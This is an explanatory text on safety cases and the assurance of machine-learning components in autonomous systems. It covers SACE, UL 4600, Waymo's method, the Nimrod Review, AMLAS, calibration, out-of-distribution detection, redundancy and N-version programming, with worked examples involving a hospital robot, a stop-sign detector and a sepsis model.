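A team can take the structure of its safety case for an autonomous agent from SACE, the University of York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues. SACE sets out eight stages, and at the end of each, the team fills in a template for part of the argument.

| Stage | What the team has to show | Example for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The description of the limits includes everything that affects safety | It mentions wet floors, ramps and lifts |
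| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The team has analysed the agent's decisions and their possible outcomes | Waiting behind a trolley could block a bed |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules for the behaviour of the whole system would control the hazards | The robot shall stop before touching a person |
| 4. Safety requirements | The requirements on each part preserve the intent of those rules | The scanner shall report an obstacle within 0.1 seconds |
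| 5. Design | The design can meet the requirements | The scanner and the camera have different weaknesses |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The team has found and dealt with dangers that the design itself creates | Low sun through a window blinds the camera |
| 7. Operation outside the limits | The agent recognises the boundary and stays safe beyond it | A burst pipe floods the corridor |
| 8. Verification | Tests or mathematical proofs show that the agent meets the requirements | The robot passes braking tests on wet vinyl |

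Teams go through the stages more than once. Choosing a camera in stage 5 may reveal a hazard that nobody considered in stage 2, and the team then has to go back.

SACE's top-level argument has separate branches for safety inside and outside the operating limits, and the hospital's nine-node case has nothing on the second. SACE diagrams use small black squares to mark places where the reader needs a further argument for trusting something, such as the list of hazards. The porter's objection belongs at one of these squares. The guidance stops at deployment, covers one agent at a time, and leaves learned components to a companion method, AMLAS.

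UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is closer to a checklist of what the case should contain. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes it as a minimum set of topics that leaves the format to the developer. The developer audits its own work, and an independent assessor then checks whether the case covers the required topics and whether its arguments and evidence are credible. On some topics the developer can depart from the standard if it gives a reason, which the assessor must judge. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, so an assessor can find that a case conforms without giving an opinion on how safe a robotaxi should be.

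Neither document deals much with whether the hospital should want the robot. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at York published in 2025, is meant to include that question. Its top level is an ethical argument about matters such as who benefits, who bears the risk and whether people can refuse. The technical safety argument supports the part about avoiding harm. For example, the camera that protects plastered legs also films patients in hospital gowns. In a purely technical case the camera is an improvement, but in a BIG argument the team also has to defend its effect on privacy, perhaps by choosing a depth sensor that records no faces.

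### Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published more about its method than about the resulting safety case. In the company's 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues set the top-level goal as the absence of unreasonable risk. The goal applies to the whole taxi service, including dispatch, roadside help and the staff who advise cars remotely. They divide the hazards into those arising from the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the running of the service.

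In its safety case, Waymo claims that the acceptance criterion for each testing method is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the cars meet it. One method tests the software in simulated and staged conflicts and compares it with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. The software has to do at least as well as the model in each group of scenarios and road users. This method covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, so Waymo needs other methods for those its own cars start. Favarò and colleagues want criteria for individual events as well as overall rates.

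Waymo writes its safety case in tables instead of diagrams, with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. In this format, the hospital team would have had to write "dry floors only" in the limitations column, which might have prompted someone to ask about mopping. The counter-argument column records which alternatives Waymo rejected and why.

At Waymo, safety specialists who did not develop the testing methods lead the writing of the safety case. The people responsible for each method check that the case describes it correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of these reviewers are internal to Waymo.

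Favarò and colleagues call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper". It contains a blank template and an outline of one example, and the evidence column holds links to internal documents. Waymo (2025) later described twelve criteria it uses to decide whether a release is ready, and acknowledged that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case. An outsider can judge from this material whether Waymo's method is sensible, but not whether Waymo applied it well. When Waymo's taxis kept passing stopped school buses, nobody could tell from the published method whether the case included a claim about school buses, or what evidence supported it.

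### Deciding how much to trust a case

The most common check is to have somebody else read the case. Hawkins and colleagues call for a more independent reviewer when the risk is higher. The reviewer may need to come from another organisation for the design of a high-risk system, while a colleague from outside the design team may be enough for a low-risk one. An outside reviewer risks less by objecting but usually doesn't know the system as well.

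*Eliminative argument* gives the reviewer a more specific job, because confidence in a claim comes from listing the reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and eliminating them one by one. If the hospital team lists eight defeaters and eliminates seven, it reports seven out of eight. This is not a probability of 87.5%, because the remaining defeater might be the one about the plastered leg, which could matter more than the other seven. The count also depends on who wrote the list, since a team could add twenty weak defeaters, eliminate them all and report 27 out of 28.

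*Assurance 2.0*, an approach developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is stricter. It calls for each step of the argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are, and for a case strong enough that no credible new information would overturn it. The team looks for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and records any doubts that remain so that someone can decide whether they are tolerable. Requiring deductive steps exposes hidden assumptions. For example, "The robot stopped in 500 tests, so it will stop in the corridor" isn't deductive without the false assumption that the corridor floor is like the test floor.

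Teams still tend to keep poor records of defeaters. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found the documentation ad hoc and inconsistent, which they warn makes it possible to game an audit. They propose a standard card that records who raised the defeater, what it is, when it came up, where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it. The wet-floor card would name the cleaner who raised the problem and list the corridors affected, the stopping distances and the new speed limit. It would also record when to reopen the question, for instance if the hospital changes its floor polish or the supplier changes the wheels.

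A card like this would be most useful years after it is written, when the engineer who understood the problem has left and a manager wants faster deliveries. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems and left user studies for future work, so it is not yet clear whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

Some researchers want to go further and quantify confidence in the whole case. The obvious method is to give each claim a probability and multiply. If the hospital's three lower claims are each 95% likely to be true and are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. With 100 such claims it falls to 0.6%, so almost any large safety case would fail. Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem but creates a worse one, because an unsafe system can score highly. If nine claims are certainly true and the tenth, that the robot stops for people,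 is certainly false, the average is still 90%.

More elaborate methods have similar problems. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. They also found that proponents usually offered an example with a sensible answer instead of an experiment. The inputs are a problem too, since a figure such as 95% is often just an engineer's opinion. Numbers make sense for parts of a case based on counts, such as failed stops per thousand, but a single figure for the whole case is more likely to mislead.

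### The Nimrod Review and the charge of bias

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe, and that a competent safety case would have caught the danger. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 but left about 40% of the hazards "open". The people involved treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with over 30 years of service was safe anyway. The Review also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for signing off the work.

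Haddon-Cave called the result a culture of "paper safety". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the same problem as a paperwork culture, in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. It also says the Review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. That is a little unfair, because Haddon-Cave did not want to abolish safety cases. He recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house and renaming them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

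Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks the problem lies in asking engineers to show that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), her best-known statement of this view, she argues that engineers given this task tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and explain away the rest, which is *confirmation bias*. She would have them try to show that the system is unsafe. According to Andrew Rae's summary of her view in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, she has also suggested that the bias spreads to the regulator, who adopts the presenters' way of thinking instead of opposing them.

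In a later paper Leveson argued that GSN diagrams make the bias worse, because their branches treat claims as independent. The repaired hospital case contains a mistake of this kind. Lowering the top speed to 0.7 metres per second fixed the braking problem, but the team ran the drills for emergency beds at 1 metre per second. A robot that needed 15 seconds to drive out of the way would now need about 21, over the 20-second limit. The two claims are on different branches, and nothing in the diagram connects them. The team has to repeat the drills and probably give the robot more places to pull in.

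There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a comparison would need many systems over many years. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, when they make many other changes, so the effect of the safety case is hard to isolate. Britain required safety cases offshore after the Piper Alpha oil platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, but the industry's equipment, training and regulator changed too.

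### How good are the defenders' replies?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work on safety cases at York, accept that confirmation bias is a risk. They reject the criticism that developers only write safety cases at the end of development, and Feakins and colleagues agree that a proper case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. Many cases fall short of this good practice. Waymo was still developing its formal case in 2023, when it already had a commercial driverless service. Waymo says the case organises safety work it had been doing for years, which seems plausible. But developers who write an argument around their existing methods are less likely to discover that one of them was wrong.

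Another reply is that bias affects every kind of regulation. An engineer in the same 2014 discussion agreed with Leveson about the bias but said it was not specific to safety cases. On a three-year, 50-person rail project, the engineer had found the safety case a good way to make sure the team had dealt with every hazard as staff came and went. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, part of the same discussion, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't suffer badly from it.

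Later events weakened the point of Ladkin's question. The FAA delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The NTSB found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly if one system activated by mistake, without testing how they would cope with all the alarms that could accompany it. Evidently, aircraft certifiers can also miss a convenient assumption. This supports the rail engineer's point that bias is everywhere, but it doesn't show that safety cases are less prone to it.

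Habli and colleagues reply that most safety activities also lack evidence that they work. This is true, and it would be odd to demand a controlled trial of safety cases but not of design reviews. That is a good reason not to abandon safety cases, but it doesn't show that they work, and a safety case that takes a team a year to write takes time the team could have spent testing brakes.

Smaller studies could test directly whether safety cases bias reviewers. Researchers could plant known flaws in a design, give half the reviewers a safety case and the other half the raw evidence, and count how many flaws each group finds. The results would not settle whether safety cases prevent accidents.

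### Safety cases and prescriptive rules

The main alternative to a safety case is *prescriptive certification*, in which the regulator writes the rules and the developer shows compliance. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* gives electrical codes as an example of rules that specify design features. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, mostly prescribes what the development process must achieve.

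Prescriptive rules are good at catching what a developer forgot or would prefer not to discuss, because somebody else chose the questions. They are also easier to check, and two inspectors should reach similar answers. They miss hazards that the rule-writers did not foresee, which is a serious weakness for a new kind of machine. They can also encourage developers to stop once they comply. Leveson lists a focus on compliance instead of building safety in among the reasons safety work is often not cost-effective.

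A safety case can address a hazard that no rule covers, but only if somebody thinks of it. In the hospital, national rules are unlikely to account for the third floor's mopping schedule, so the safety case has to. However, a rule requiring sensors to cover the full height of a mobile robot would have addressed the hazard to the plastered leg before anyone drew a diagram.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed turning successful safety arguments into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues object that this would remove the flexibility that justified using safety cases. The objection is right for the argument as a whole but less convincing for the parts that come up in every project. UL 4600 already combines the two approaches by making certain topics compulsory without prescribing the argument. For the hospital robot, that probably means fixed rules for brakes, sensor coverage and emergency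 stops, and a safety case for everything that depends on the building and the people in it.

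## Assuring the learned components

A hospital robot that uses a camera to avoid a patient's plastered leg relies on a trained network to find the leg in the image. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the companion method to SACE, covers learned components like this one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network that finds road signs.

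AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which people label examples and the network learns to reproduce the labels. Each of its six stages supplies part of the safety case.

| Stage | What the team produces | What the team checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, in ordinary terms | They reflect the hazards of the whole system |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the model | A model that met the targets would be safe in the system |
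| 3. Data | Separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate |
| 4. Learning | A chosen model and a log of decisions | The model meets the targets on the internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Test results, and sometimes mathematical proofs | The model meets the targets on data its developers never used |
| 6. Deployment | The model running in the real system, and a list of assumptions | It still meets the requirements there |

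As with SACE, the team can return from a late stage to an earlier one. If the component fails in fog at stage 5, for example, the team may need to collect more foggy images.

### From a hazard to a measurable requirement

In the example from Paterson and colleagues, a car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. The team first decides how many missed signs are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Suppose the limit is one missed sign in 500,000 miles, and the car passes 200 stop signs every 1,000 miles. The car passes 100,000 signs in 500,000 miles, so it must miss no more than 1 in 100,000.

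The camera takes many pictures of each sign as the car approaches, so the network can miss the sign in some frames without the car missing it altogether. The car also needs room to stop comfortably from its top speed on a bad road. Taking these factors into account, Paterson and colleagues give the network three requirements:

- It detects stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
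- It reports a stop sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. At ten frames a second, the 1% limit still allows up to 360 false detections an hour, so the software that controls the brakes has to wait until several frames show the same object.

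In stage 2, the team translates these requirements into quantities it can measure from the network's output, which is boxes on an image rather than distances in metres. A common measure of position is *intersection over union*, the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, the result is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. Paterson and colleagues combine this measure with the rates of missed and false detections in a score called *mean average precision*, and require at least 0.90. They also require the same score across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and objects hiding it.

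A combined score is convenient, but well-placed boxes can make up for missed signs, so the team has to show that a model scoring 0.90 also meets each of the three original requirements. Keeping three separate limits would be simpler. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

Translating a safety requirement into a measurable rule can also lose part of its meaning. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues turn a requirement to find pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position into a rule that no bounding box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box containing the whole person. On its own, this rule would accept a box that covers only the person's head. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term *semantic gap* for the wider problem that nobody can completely specify what an autonomous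 system should do.

### Why a good average is weak evidence

Suppose a detector running at ten frames a second misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian for a full second, or ten frames in a row, would be 0.05¹⁰, about 1 in 10 trillion.

But consecutive frames show almost the same picture, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. Suppose the detector always misses 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at night, and misses the other 99% in about 4% of frames. The average miss rate is still about 5%, but ten misses in a row are about 100 billion times more likely than if misses were independent.

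The stop sign requirement has the same weakness if the team averages over all frames. If a detector finds 95 of 100 signs in every frame where they appear, and never finds the other five, it scores 95%. But it misses 1 sign in 20, and the limit in the example was 1 in 100,000.

A better test counts people or signs instead of frames. The team can report how many the detector failed to find in time for the vehicle to stop, and the longest run of frames in which it missed each one. The team should then check what the missed ones have in common. It should count and examine false detections the same way, because the network may mistake an advertisement for a stop sign in every frame, and a rule that requires a detection in several frames would not catch that error.

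### Judging the data

Training examples replace a written specification, so errors in the data are errors in the specification. Paterson and colleagues judge data by four criteria. Data are *relevant* if they resemble what the network will meet in use, *complete* if they cover the required range of conditions, *balanced* if they include enough examples of each class, and *accurate* if the labels are right.

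In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) applies these criteria to the same sign detector. The developers took about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign in Germany, but the car is for Britain. To make the data relevant, they remove images of signs that Britain doesn't use. They would also need to look for British signs missing from the German images. For accuracy, they train labellers to draw each box around the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it, and then check a random sample.

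The balance requirement is that every sign has the same number of images. The German data contain few warnings about particular animals, so the developers merge these into one class. This makes the class sizes more even, but the network can no longer tell the animal warnings apart. That is probably harmless for deer and cattle, but merging speed limits would be dangerous.

Completeness is the hardest criterion to meet. In the example, rain, fog and glare each have four levels, and lighting, damage and obstruction each have three. That gives 1,728 combinations of conditions, or about 74,000 across 43 classes of sign, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations cannot occur, but many others will have no real photograph.

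Developers can fill some gaps with artificial images. Hawkins's example uses generative AI to add rain and glare, and simple mathematical models to add fog. Artificial rain may look right to a person but still differ from real rain in ways that affect a network. If the team makes its test images the same way, the tests will not reveal the difference.

### Training, verification and deployment

For stage 4, the developers in the example start with a network from a driverless truck, because it has already learned from similar scenes. They train many candidates and discard those that fail the targets on the internal test data. Then they choose among the rest by weighing missed signs against false detections. With many candidates, the chosen network probably scored well partly by luck, so its score on that data tends to overstate its performance.

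This is one reason for having separate verification data, which people outside the development team assemble. Unlike the training data, the verification data don't have to be balanced, and they should contain many difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

The verification team also adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model scores at least 0.90 until the haze setting reaches 0.5. For some networks, the team can prove that no haze below a certain level will change the answer on a given image. The proof covers only the images the team tried and its mathematical model of haze. Somebody still has to work out how many metres of visibility a setting of 0.5 represents. In 2025 Paterson and colleagues reported that such proofs did not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry.

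The last stage deals with changes that happen when the model leaves the laboratory. A car's computer may have less memory than the training machine, so developers often store the network's weights less precisely. This can change the network's answers, so the team repeats the verification tests on the car's hardware. It also records its assumptions about the cameras, software and surroundings so that people can check them in service. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer system whose use revealed a hazard its designers had not identified. The software could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

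### Results by situation and patient group

Splitting the results by situation can reveal some of the failures that an average hides. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, did this for an object detector that they tested on a public collection of driving images. These are some of their results for people:

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
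| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall rate is low, perhaps partly because many of the people are distant or mostly hidden. Herd and colleagues count every miss equally, although they acknowledge that missing someone nearby and fully visible is more serious.

Only 22 of the 24,650 people were in fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector had missed all 22, the overall rate would still have been 65%.

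To avoid extreme conclusions from small numbers, Herd and colleagues start each count with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This turns 5 out of 22 into 6 out of 24, or 25%. The detector missed the collection's only truck on a foggy night, for which the method gives an estimate of 33% instead of zero. Each estimate also gets an uncertainty score of 2 / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of real cases. The score is 0.67 for the truck, 0.08 for people in fog and 0.0001 for all people together.

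The same method gives a plausible range of about 10% to 44% for the true detection rate in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues suggest either keeping the system out of those conditions or collecting more data in them. A developer should probably do both, because even 44% is far below the rate in clear daylight.

This approach needs plenty of data for every situation and correctly labelled conditions. If someone labels clear images as foggy, the easy detections will raise the estimated performance in fog. The approach also can't reveal a failure linked to something nobody recorded, such as dark clothing.

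Clinical models need a similar breakdown by age, sex, ethnicity, other illnesses and hospital. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 patients with sepsis and detects it in 90% of the 900 younger patients and 50% of the 100 older ones. Its overall detection rate is 86%, even though it misses sepsis in half the older patients.

A model can also perform poorly in a hospital that did not supply its training data. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, in an independent validation, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model detected only 33% of cases and only 12% of its alarms were correct. A hospital has good reason to test such a model on its own patients before using it.

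### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. The AI Clinician suggests doses of intravenous fluid and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. It learned from hospital records by *reinforcement learning*, which looks for the decisions that lead to the highest total reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died.

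Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to this model in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Doctors do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, so a requirement to give the correct dose would be impossible to check. The researchers therefore defined four kinds of decision that clinicians consider dangerous. One is giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure, and another is giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

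They then trained a new version with a 30-point penalty for each of these decisions, an amount they found by trial and error. The records contained 984,269 decision points.

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians. In an earlier comparison across four types of decision, the original model had done better than clinicians on three, and the difference on the fourth was not statistically significant.

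This is useful evidence, but the retrained model still recommended a dangerous option almost 19,000 times. A penalty discourages a decision without ruling it out. A simple rule outside the model could block the maximum dose for a patient with high blood pressure. It is harder to write a rule that prevents low blood pressure from going untreated, because the rule would have to choose a treatment.

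Some of the decisions labelled unsafe may also have been right. Doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose after a brain haemorrhage, and the records probably included some dying patients whose low pressure the staff chose not to treat. Clinicians were more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

Nobody in this study treated a patient on the model's advice, and Festor and colleagues did not assess how doing so would have affected patients. They also left out AMLAS's work on data and field testing. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the model's training data came from 17,083 patients in a database of Boston intensive care admissions between 2001 and 2012. A hospital elsewhere would need a good argument that its patients and their treatment are similar. *Artificial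 Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective, and that unsupervised use would need stronger evidence.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Many models give a confidence score with each answer. A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters when other software uses the scores, for example to decide whether to brake now or wait for another frame.

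Developers measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. A common way to correct an overconfident network is *temperature scaling*, which divides its raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. If there are two possible answers and their raw scores differ by 4, the network's confidence in the higher-scoring answer is 98%. Dividing the scores by 2 reduces it to 88%. The same answer still scores highest, so the correction does not make the network more accurate.

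Calibration is also an average. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 images and is right on 900 of them. It is perfectly calibrated across the whole set, even if it is right on 837 of 900 clear images (93%) and only 63 of 100 foggy ones. Its confidence would then be far too high in fog, where a warning to another part of the car might matter most.

*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to identify inputs that differ from the training data. A simple detector flags inputs for which the network's confidence is low. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from its representations of the training images. A third kind uses a second network, trained to reconstruct familiar images, and flags any image that this network reconstructs badly.

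All these detectors can fail. A network may give a wrong answer with high confidence, so an alarm triggered by low confidence won't catch it. If the network's internal description leaves out the feature that makes an image unusual, a detector that relies on that description will treat the image as ordinary. Developers also tune and test the detector on unfamiliar images they thought of, and the car may encounter other kinds.

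False alarms are a further problem because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 1% of familiar ones. In a million frames, it will catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms. At ten frames a second, that is a false alarm about every ten seconds. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar frames.

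A network can fail on inputs that resemble its training data. For example, it may have trained on thousands of people in dark clothing and still often miss them. An out-of-distribution detector can therefore support a runtime monitor, but the network may still fail on inputs that the detector accepts.

### What the sectors ask for

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers machine learning in road vehicles, and ISO already lists it for revision. According to Hawkins, developers must trace each requirement on their data to a safety requirement and analyse how gaps in the data could lead to a violation. Every test needs pass and fail criteria. If the model meets its requirements only in some conditions, the developers must tell the people designing the rest of the vehicle, who can then add another safeguard or narrow the operating limits.

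EASA's aviation guidance for systems that assist or work with people includes *learning assurance*. EASA expects evidence that a system works within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests and controls on the selection, labelling and representativeness of data. EASA (2026) proposed extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems whose human user is remote or absent, with comments due by August. EASA's formal rules are at an earlier stage. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a first proposal on assistance and human-machine collaboration, and a second, planned for 2026, that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

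For medical devices, the US, Canadian and British regulators published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. Under these principles, developers should use data that represent the intended patients, keep training and test sets separate, consider important subgroups when testing, and assess the clinician and the model as a team. The principles are much less detailed than ISO/PAS 8800, but testing by subgroup would be useful for cars too. A maker of driverless taxis could report detection rates for children and wheelchair users as well as for pedestrians in general.

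None of these documents sets a single minimum accuracy for all models, which is sensible because the required accuracy depends on the hazard. Developers have to justify their chosen figure in the safety case.

A developer who follows the guidance will still have gaps in that justification. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine what is missing for AI-based systems to reach the same level of integrity as conventional safety-critical ones. Among other things, they recommend building causal models of the system and its environment, so that developers can make more rigorous claims about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent.

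Rain puts drops on the camera lens and makes the road slippery, so the car may detect a pedestrian later just when it needs more distance to stop. A team that studies detection and braking separately could miss the combined effect, while a causal model would connect them. However, like an STPA diagram, the model would include only what somebody thought of. Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will remain, and want developers to keep revising the safety argument and be open about how strong each claim is. For the detector that Herd and colleagues tested, that would mean reporting that it found 5 of 22 people in fog, alongside its 65% average.

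## Redundancy and runtime monitors

If a team knows that its detector misses people in fog but cannot train a much better one, it can add other parts to catch the mistakes. *Redundancy* means giving several parts the same job, so that the system still works if one of them fails. A *runtime monitor* is a simpler, checkable component that watches the agent while it runs and can override it.

### The arithmetic of voting

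Suppose three channels, each with its own sensor and computer, decide whether a robot arm should stop, and the arm follows the majority. Each channel works with probability *R*, and the channels fail independently. All three work with probability *R*³. Exactly two work with probability 3*R*²(1 − *R*), since any of the three could be the one that fails. The majority is right in both cases, so the reliability of the whole system is:

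*R*³ + 3*R*²(1 − *R*) = 3*R*² − 2*R*³

If each channel fails 1% of the time, *R* is 0.99 and the system fails about 0.03% of the time, roughly 34 times less often than a single channel. This assumes that the part that counts the votes doesn't fail.

A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause, such as the loss of a shared power supply, disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Suppose each channel fails 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures have a cause that disables all three channels. These shared failures happen 0.1% of the time, and voting can't help with them. The remaining failures, 0.9% per channel, are independent, and voting reduces their contribution to about 0.024%. The system then fails about 0.12% of the time, about four times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

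Shared causes of failure matter more as the channels become more reliable. If each channel failed only 0.1% of the time and the failures were independent, the voted system would fail 0.0003% of the time. If a tenth of each channel's failures had shared causes, the system would fail about 0.01% of the time, or 34 times as often.

The voting rule also matters. Suppose three independent detectors each miss 5% of people and give a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes:

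| The arm stops if | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any detector reports a person | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| At least two do | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| All three do | 14.3% | 0.0001% |

With only two channels, a disagreement shows that there is a fault but not which channel has it. Swedish railways once ran two signalling programs side by side and turned the signals red if the programs' results differed.

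### Programs that fail together

Copies of a machine part tend to wear out at different times, but copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. In *N-version programming*, separate teams therefore write the program from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

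Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the million tests. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification.

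The programs were short and solved a single problem, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment 40 years later with AI coding agents and found the same pattern (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). The agents worked from the original specification, and 48 of their programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

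Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average was 173. Voting worked well against that program's errors but much less well against mistakes that several programs shared, and the worst group of three failed 419 times.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify a team's assumption that its own software versions fail independently.

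### Several neural networks

Networks trained on similar images are likely to fail in similar cases. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small networks to recognise letters or objects in photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the networks always fail together. When both networks trained on the same images, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.74. Changing the design of one network made hardly any difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for objects.

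If two networks each fail on a fraction *p* of inputs and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both fail on a fraction *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of inputs. When *p* is 1%, both fail on 0.01% of inputs if their errors are uncorrelated and on 0.6% if the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, the second network is correct on only 40% of the inputs where the first fails, instead of 99%.

Bad weather alone can make detectors' failures correlated. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of people in clear weather and 41% in fog, and a tenth of the people are in fog. Each detector misses 5% of people overall. Even if their failures are independent within each kind of weather, both detectors miss about 1.7% of people, compared with the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

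More recent measurements on driving scenes also favour combining different designs. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. They calculated how often at least one detector in a group was right, counting both real objects and false detections. One detector alone scored 81%. Adding another from the same family raised this to 84%, while the best pair of unrelated designs reached 93%. Five different designs reached 96%. All five were wrong in the remaining 4% of cases, so no voting rule could have produced the right answer.

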